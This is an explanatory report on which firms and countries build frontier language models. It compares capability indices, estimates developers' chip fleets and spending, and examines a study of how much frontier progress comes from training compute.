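# Who Builds Frontier Language Models: Firm Resources and National Research Output as Predictors

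## What is a frontier language model, and who builds one today?

A large language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions, reason through problems and carry out tasks, such as writing and running software. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of any model at the time of its release. Which models count as frontier therefore changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but dozens of models now outscore it, including some that are free to download.

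Very few organisations build frontier models. To predict which of them will build the next one, forecasters use data on firms' resources (computing power, money and staff) and countries' research output (papers, citations and patents). They first have to decide what counts as a leading model and who counts as its builder.

### How developers make a model

The developer is the organisation that trains the model, whether or not it owns the computers. In the first stage, pretraining, staff gather text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. This process repeats across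 the whole collection. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, describes leading models trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days.

A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage often called "post-training". They use worked examples of good answers and also reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Developers can run reinforcement learning at great scale when a computer can do the grading, as with a sum that has a known answer or a program that must pass tests. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer.

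Developers choose how to balance the stages. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the 2026 model.

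Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per token for each parameter in use, so a hypothetical model using 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels the estimate speculative. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 95 days to perform the operations estimated for GPT-5. Since developers use several kinds of chip, analysts add up their fleets in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

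Frontier developers seldom publish their training compute. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware used and how long it ran, or by counting operations from the model's design and data. Where neither is possible, compute can be estimated from benchmark scores. Those estimates can mislead anyone testing whether compute predicts capability, because they are already based on capability.

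Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, though these figures include the cost of serving customers. Skilled staff matter because much of the process requires judgement about which data to keep, which tasks to set for reinforcement learning, and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one job. Good choices can also reduce the number of chips needed. Improvements in methods and data that let a model reach a given capability with less training compute are called algorithmic progress.

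### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and any single benchmark wears out. Once strong models get nearly everything right, the test no longer separates them, and a very hard test separates nobody at the bottom. Besides, two models often have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round these problems by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that model *m* will score on benchmark *b*

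score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b the steepness with which scores rise as capability does, and σ an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and two units above, 88%.

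A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Overlap makes up for the missing scores, because if models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, A and C can be compared. The calculation uses neither dates nor training compute, so a forecaster can fairly ask whether compute explains the result.

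The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. Differences are what carry meaning, and the pace of progress gives a way to read them. Since the first reasoning models the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI found, compared with 6 for models without that training. Five points are therefore worth about four months. (A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, some months before o1, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation.)

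In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index so that it gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, as well as scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A gap of a point or two between the top models is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is more capable.

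A single overall score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a software engineering benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than it predicts on a test involving images. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reported the same pattern in September 2026. Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do so more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

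### Ranking by votes

The website Arena ranks models by popular preference. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply. By April 2026 the site had collected over 3.5 million votes, according to *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a summary by the Japanese bank MUFG. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes corrections for two biases in votes from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier replies in the conversation came from a model by the same company.

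Rating gaps on Arena correspond to small differences in voter preference. In September 2026, Arena rated Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 1475. Under Arena's rating formula, this 31-point gap means voters would choose the Claude model about 54% of the time, though it cost about 190 times as much per token.

The ECI and Arena can disagree badly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November, both had Arena ratings of 1503 in the week to 22 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the standings by the Chinese news site IT之家. On the ECI they are about 19 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. This is probably because both models can handle most everyday requests, so people vote based on style. The ECI is the better measure of who builds the most *capable* model, and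 Arena is a useful check on whether ordinary users notice the difference.

### The leading developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make up the top group. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set an ECI record of 174. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged the model bad at software engineering.

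Google's claim to be a frontier developer rests on its Gemini 4 family. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. Google looks stronger on Arena, where users vote on models. Gemini 4 Carbon (1527), Argon (1520) and Neon (1513) held the top three places there in late November. Kan and colleagues thought Neon was a big improvement but still overrated.

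None of these positions is secure. IT之家 listed Anthropic models in the top three places on Arena in the week to 6 September, and eleven weeks later Google held all three. On the ECI, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. Epoch AI calculated that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

The field is wide behind the top group. The table lists each developer's best model as of early August 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores. The last column shows how many months that model came out after the first model from any developer to score at least as high.

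| Developer | Country | Model | Released | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157 | 4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 154 | 8 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154 | 7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 154 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152 | 7 |
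| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150 | 9 |
| MiniMax | China | M3 | June 2026 | 148 | 10 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 143 | 14 |
| Mistral | France | Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 143 | 16 |

The best Chinese developers were level with the American followers or slightly ahead of them, though the error ranges overlap. Mistral, the main contender outside the United States and China, was much further back. A table like this can make a strong developer look weak when it is between releases. For example, Google's best score at that point was 155, below Kimi K3's, but Gemini 4 Argon came out within two months.

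Most of the followers have released newer models since. Meta is the hardest to classify because its Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena in late November with a score of 1511, ahead of every Anthropic and OpenAI model. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488.

Many of the followers publish open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. The training code is usually not public. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI classified, 80 were released without their training code and 4 with open-source training code.

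### Notable models are a longer list

"Notable" is a term from Epoch AI's database, whose curators select models for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. In Stanford HAI's tally for 2025, 87 of the 95 notable models came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other bodies and one from academia alone, after a long decline in university-built models. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, while DeepSeek, South Korea's LG AI Research and Tsinghua University had 4 each. These counts credit joint projects to every partner.

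Far fewer models reach the frontier. In Epoch AI's record, only seven models released in 2025 set a new ECI high, five from OpenAI and two from Google. A model can be notable because it is the best of its size or in its language, or because researchers cite it a lot, and a company that releases many variants gets many entries. Alibaba has eleven entries to Anthropic's seven, but in 2026 Anthropic set ECI records in June and November and Alibaba set none. The list also grows later. The 2025 count in the online edition of Stanford HAI's chapter has risen from 50 to 59 for the United States and from 30 to 35 for China. The list measures how broad the activity is, and a forecaster who uses it to rank the best models will go wrong.

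### Firm or country

People who use firm resources to predict who will build frontier language models assume that companies hold the scarce inputs. On this view, published research gives no company an edge because every rival can read it. A company's advantage comes from how many chips it can run, how much it can spend and whom it employs.

Forecasting by country instead assumes that ideas and trained people move more easily between organisations in the same country than across borders. If they do, a large national stock of papers and patents should raise every domestic developer's odds of building a frontier model. This approach also assumes that a country's total resources matter, however they are distributed, because a national sum counts a thousand laboratories with a few chips each as much as one firm that could train a frontier model.

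Epoch AI found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This delay, from a leading model's release to the first rival that matches it, is called the capability gap. The leading firm changed repeatedly over the same period, but the leading country did not, so this record cannot show which national trait produced the American lead. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American lead is therefore at least as consistent with an advantage in chips as with one in research.

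Assigning a model to a country also requires a judgment. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. One Epoch AI table lists its Gemini 3 Pro under the United States, and another lists it under the United Kingdom. The unbroken American run depends on counting the model as American.

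## How much computing power and money does each developer have?

Frontier developers rarely publish how many chips they run, so Epoch AI estimates their fleets from the data-centre power capacity that some have published and from several cloud bills that journalists have obtained. To convert other chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can do different amounts of useful work, because the unit measures rated speed.

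### Estimating a fleet from its electricity

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

The 1.9 gigawatts could be the power the computing equipment draws, or the power whole buildings draw, including their cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it covers the equipment alone. If it covers whole buildings, it is 1.1 to 1.7 times what the equipment draws. After allowing for this, and for rounding and reporting errors, Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equipment draws 1.95 gigawatts.

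Epoch AI then works out which chips that electricity runs. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, allowing time for installation. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s in a year, each drawing 1,500 watts, and a million older A100s, each drawing 1,000 watts. The H100s would account for 60% of the electricity, so a developer that added 100 megawatts that year would have added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s.

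An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt can run nearly 690 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt can run about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mixed fleet averages about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.74 million for 1,950 megawatts.

Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its plausible range, and reports the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. For OpenAI, that range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 based on the bill and 384,000 based on electricity.

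### Estimating a fleet from its bills

Anthropic has not published its power capacity for 2024, so Epoch AI relies on its spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising throughout, the annual rate by the end of 2024 was higher than that year's total. Epoch AI fits a growth curve to the two totals and estimates that the rate at that point was about $3.58 billion a year.

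It then assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent, slightly below the usual rental price in 2024, because Anthropic had long contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. At that rate, renting one H100-equivalent for a year (8,760 hours) would cost about $17,080. Dividing $3.58 billion by that amount gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

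Estimates of computing power based on spending depend heavily on the rental price, which has changed a lot since 2024. In 2026 Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX for $920 million a month, which is about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That much would rent about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the 2024 price but only about 1 million at the price Google agreed to pay. Anthropic combines cheap long contracts with expensive short ones, so neither number is a good estimate of its computing power.

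Epoch AI also uses electricity to estimate Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, but the figure comes from a competitor's memo, in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and assumes that about half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. It estimates a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, supports a total of this size because it alone held about 470,000. Anthropic's cloud bill fits the estimate less well, since it was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while Anthropic's power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's by the memo's figures. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

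### What the estimates can rank

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's frontier AI division, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
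| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI's position is the most certain, because its entire range is below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and overlaps only with Meta's. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which does not change this.

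The order of the top two is much less certain. If the errors in the estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more computing power than DeepMind, and about a 90% chance that it had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI is more confident, calling it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025. There is only about a 70% chance that Anthropic had more computing power than Meta.

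The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ slightly in what they cover. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their cloud platforms, and Anthropic pays for the computing, so Epoch AI counts it in Anthropic's total. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI does not pay for those chips, and its published capacity probably leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

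All five totals include the chips used for inference, which means running models for customers. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between inference and research in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for developing new models. A developer with fewer users could do as much research with fewer chips. Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for Chinese developers.

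### Renting and owning

Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing capacity they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. A ranking of developers by ownership would put Google and Meta far ahead and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

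Google is the largest owner. It had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). DeepMind could use less than a third of that. Epoch AI first removes chips that Google had bought but not yet installed, which leaves about 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of this half served outside customers, including Anthropic, and some ran Gemini for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of it. The other half covered DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products, but also advertising, maps and other services, and Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part at 57%. DeepMind's share of the whole is then

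0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million. Google disclosed only the even split between Cloud and everything else. The 35% and 57% are informed guesses, which is why DeepMind's interval is so wide.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running, but it uses many of them to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Epoch AI attributes about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range from a third to four-fifths, and adds a small amount that Meta rented.

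The central estimates for all five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at around 16 million, so the five had less than 40% of it. That left plenty of capacity for a developer with enough money to bid for.

Rented capacity can also move quickly from one developer to another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Until then Epoch AI had assumed that SpaceXAI used all of both sites. SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year because SpaceX was expanding so fast. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would mean that OpenAI has largely lost its lead over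 Anthropic.

### What developers spend and earn

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, so their accounts show most clearly what frontier development costs. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for their spending on computing, which include running costs such as cloud rent but exclude the upfront cost of building data centres. Many of the figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI warns against treating any single one as completely reliable.

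| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned for the year |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | nearly $10 billion in July–September |

Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. About half of that quarter's spending went on chips rented at short notice. The company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

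Revenue has grown even faster. Companies often report it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic's was $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, which has not yet been audited, is consistent with that run rate.

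Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share of such sales. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that its method would reduce Anthropic's run rate by about a quarter. That would lower Anthropic's $65 billion to about $49 billion, which is still more than OpenAI's run rate.

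### The cost of a training run

The final training run accounts for little of this money. A run of GPT-5's estimated size would occupy 20,000 H100s for about 95 days, or about 46 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $1.95 an hour each would cost about $90 million. A run ten times as large would cost about $900 million at the same price.

OpenAI spent around $8 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, so a $90 million run would be about 1% of the total. Epoch AI, using press reports of Anthropic's projections, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research computing that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Most of the research money pays for experiments, in which developers test many designs, data mixtures and training methods at smaller scale. Some large runs never lead to a product. For example, Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s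 and never released it.

A company with $100 million could rent enough chips to repeat a training run of GPT-5's size, but it would first have to know how to design the run. Annual research spending, which is in the billions, is a better guide to which companies can afford to compete.

### How developers pay for it

In 2025 Anthropic earned $4.5 billion and spent $6.8 billion on computing. Investors had to cover the difference and all other costs, including salaries. Between July and September 2026 it earned $17.0 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on computing, so customers now pay for all of its computing and about $7 billion of other costs. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps to make better models. The loop favours developers that already have popular products, while a developer whose models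 fall behind will have less to spend on catching up.

Anthropic still spends about as much as it earns. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It will spread the payments over many years, but its revenue has to keep growing to cover them.

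Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One funding round in May raised $65 billion, and *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investors' guide, reports that $15 billion of it came from large cloud companies. These companies thus supply some of the money Anthropic spends renting their chips. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

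Lenders will also finance chips if a developer promises to rent them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments will repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips to recover money. Broadcom, which profits when developers install more TPUs, will cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last.

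Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit frontier developers in the near term. The deal supports this for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the programme. The deal is weaker evidence about developers without a supplier like Broadcom to share the risk.

Google and Meta fund AI development with profits from advertising and other businesses, while Anthropic relies on customers and investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, similar to the roughly $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development that year. Google also gets more computing power per dollar because it designs its own chips and pays no profit margin to a cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent costs Google under $1 an hour. Meta's advertising business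 brings in over $200 billion a year. DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can grow without first winning paying customers, but each has to compete for chips with the businesses that fund it.

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The five companies have started to borrow much more.

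### Chinese developers' revenue

Six leading Chinese companies together had about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), a study by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho for Epoch AI. 张's article on the study for a Chinese financial news site, *国内"AI六小龙"营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, lists each company's annualised revenue as of September 2026. ByteDance had about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models and leave out much of their other AI business.

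Chinese developers can have low revenue even when many people use their models, because they charge less and many of their models are open-weight, which lets other companies sell access to them. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, it at first handled 88% of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Twenty days later, 26 competitors were offering the model, eight of them at a lower price, and Z.ai's share had fallen to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

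Revenue also understates what the Chinese companies can spend. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, including a similar revenue total of $10.7 billion for the same six companies and Kuaishou. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data centre investment in the United States. The categories may not match exactly, but the investment gap is closer to six to one than to the ten to one gap in revenue.

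Outside investors supply part of the money. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. The 2026 total is still less than half of what Anthropic raised in its May round. The larger Chinese companies can pay for AI out of their other businesses, as Google and Meta do, but their finances are under strain too. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined 170 billion yuan of cash left after investment in the first half of 2025, but a shortfall of 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

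## Does the developer with the most computing power build the best model?

OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025, but Anthropic, with about two-thirds as much, set the ECI record in November 2026. This one case is weak evidence, because the top developers change places every few months. Broader evidence from 2026 seems contradictory. A statistical study found that larger training runs account for most of the improvement in frontier models, but Anthropic's chief science officer, who can see data that was unavailable for the study, attributes most of it to better methods.

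### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Then they fitted this equation:

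ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, because a model scoring near 0% or 100% has less room to move than one near 50%. The period term is the same for every model released in the same period and captures methods that spread across the whole field. The developer term is the same for every model from one company and captures the "secret sauce" of the title, such as better data or engineering that rivals lack. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

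A tenfold increase in training compute raises the log-odds of a model's score by 0.789. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so its log-odds are 0. Ten times the compute would raise its log-odds to 0.79 and its odds to e^0.79, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a score of 69%. Another tenfold increase would raise the score to 83%.

Dividing the other terms by 0.789, the increase in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, converts them into compute on a log scale. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) with the same compute and developer. A developer in the first period would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5 times, the compute to reach the same log-odds. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so improvements in shared methods had the same effect as multiplying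 compute by roughly 3.5 each year.

Developers differed in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as them. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company, where those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Across all 809 models, training compute explains only 32% of the differences in scores, and 47% is specific to individual models. Compute accounts for much more of the performance of frontier models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2, an increase far larger than any of the differences in efficiency. They attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance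 and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

### Weak points in the estimate

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The study uses a figure from the website LifeArchitect that works out to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about a tenth as much, 3.8 × 10²⁶. With Epoch AI's estimate, compute would have increased about 470-fold since Llama 2. At the same 0.789 per tenfold increase, that would add 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still be the largest contributor to the total improvement of 2.5, but its contribution would no longer exceed that total.

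The figure of 0.789 may also be too high for frontier models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to 61 larger models from ten major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.467, enough to raise a score from 50% to 61%. The table applies both sets of coefficients to the step from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, using the study's compute figures.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | All 809 models | Larger models from major developers |
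|---|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Peculiar to the two models | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the right-hand column, shared and company methods together contribute 1.5, nearly as much as compute. This column is also biased, but in the opposite direction, because errors in the compute figures tend to make the effect of compute look smaller than it is, and the figures for large closed models contain the biggest errors. Mertens and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. A second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems, gave a similar result, with compute explaining about three-quarters of frontier performance.

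The study has little evidence about the companies that matter most to this question. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI apparently had no more than three models each in the data. Their efficiency estimates range from about 9 to 13 times that of small developers, but the errors are so large that the true advantage could be zero. The 809 models also represent fewer than 809 separate experiments. The study's main source is a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and 770 of its entries trace back to 211 base models that other people had adapted.

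Some of the efficiency that the study credits to developers probably came from larger models. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, or on text that a larger one has written. The equation counts only the compute used to train the small model. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, learned partly from such synthetic text. According to Epoch AI's figures, Phi-4 used less than a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute but scored 131 on the ECI to GPT-4's 126. This makes Microsoft look extremely efficient, but its method requires a larger model that someone has already trained.

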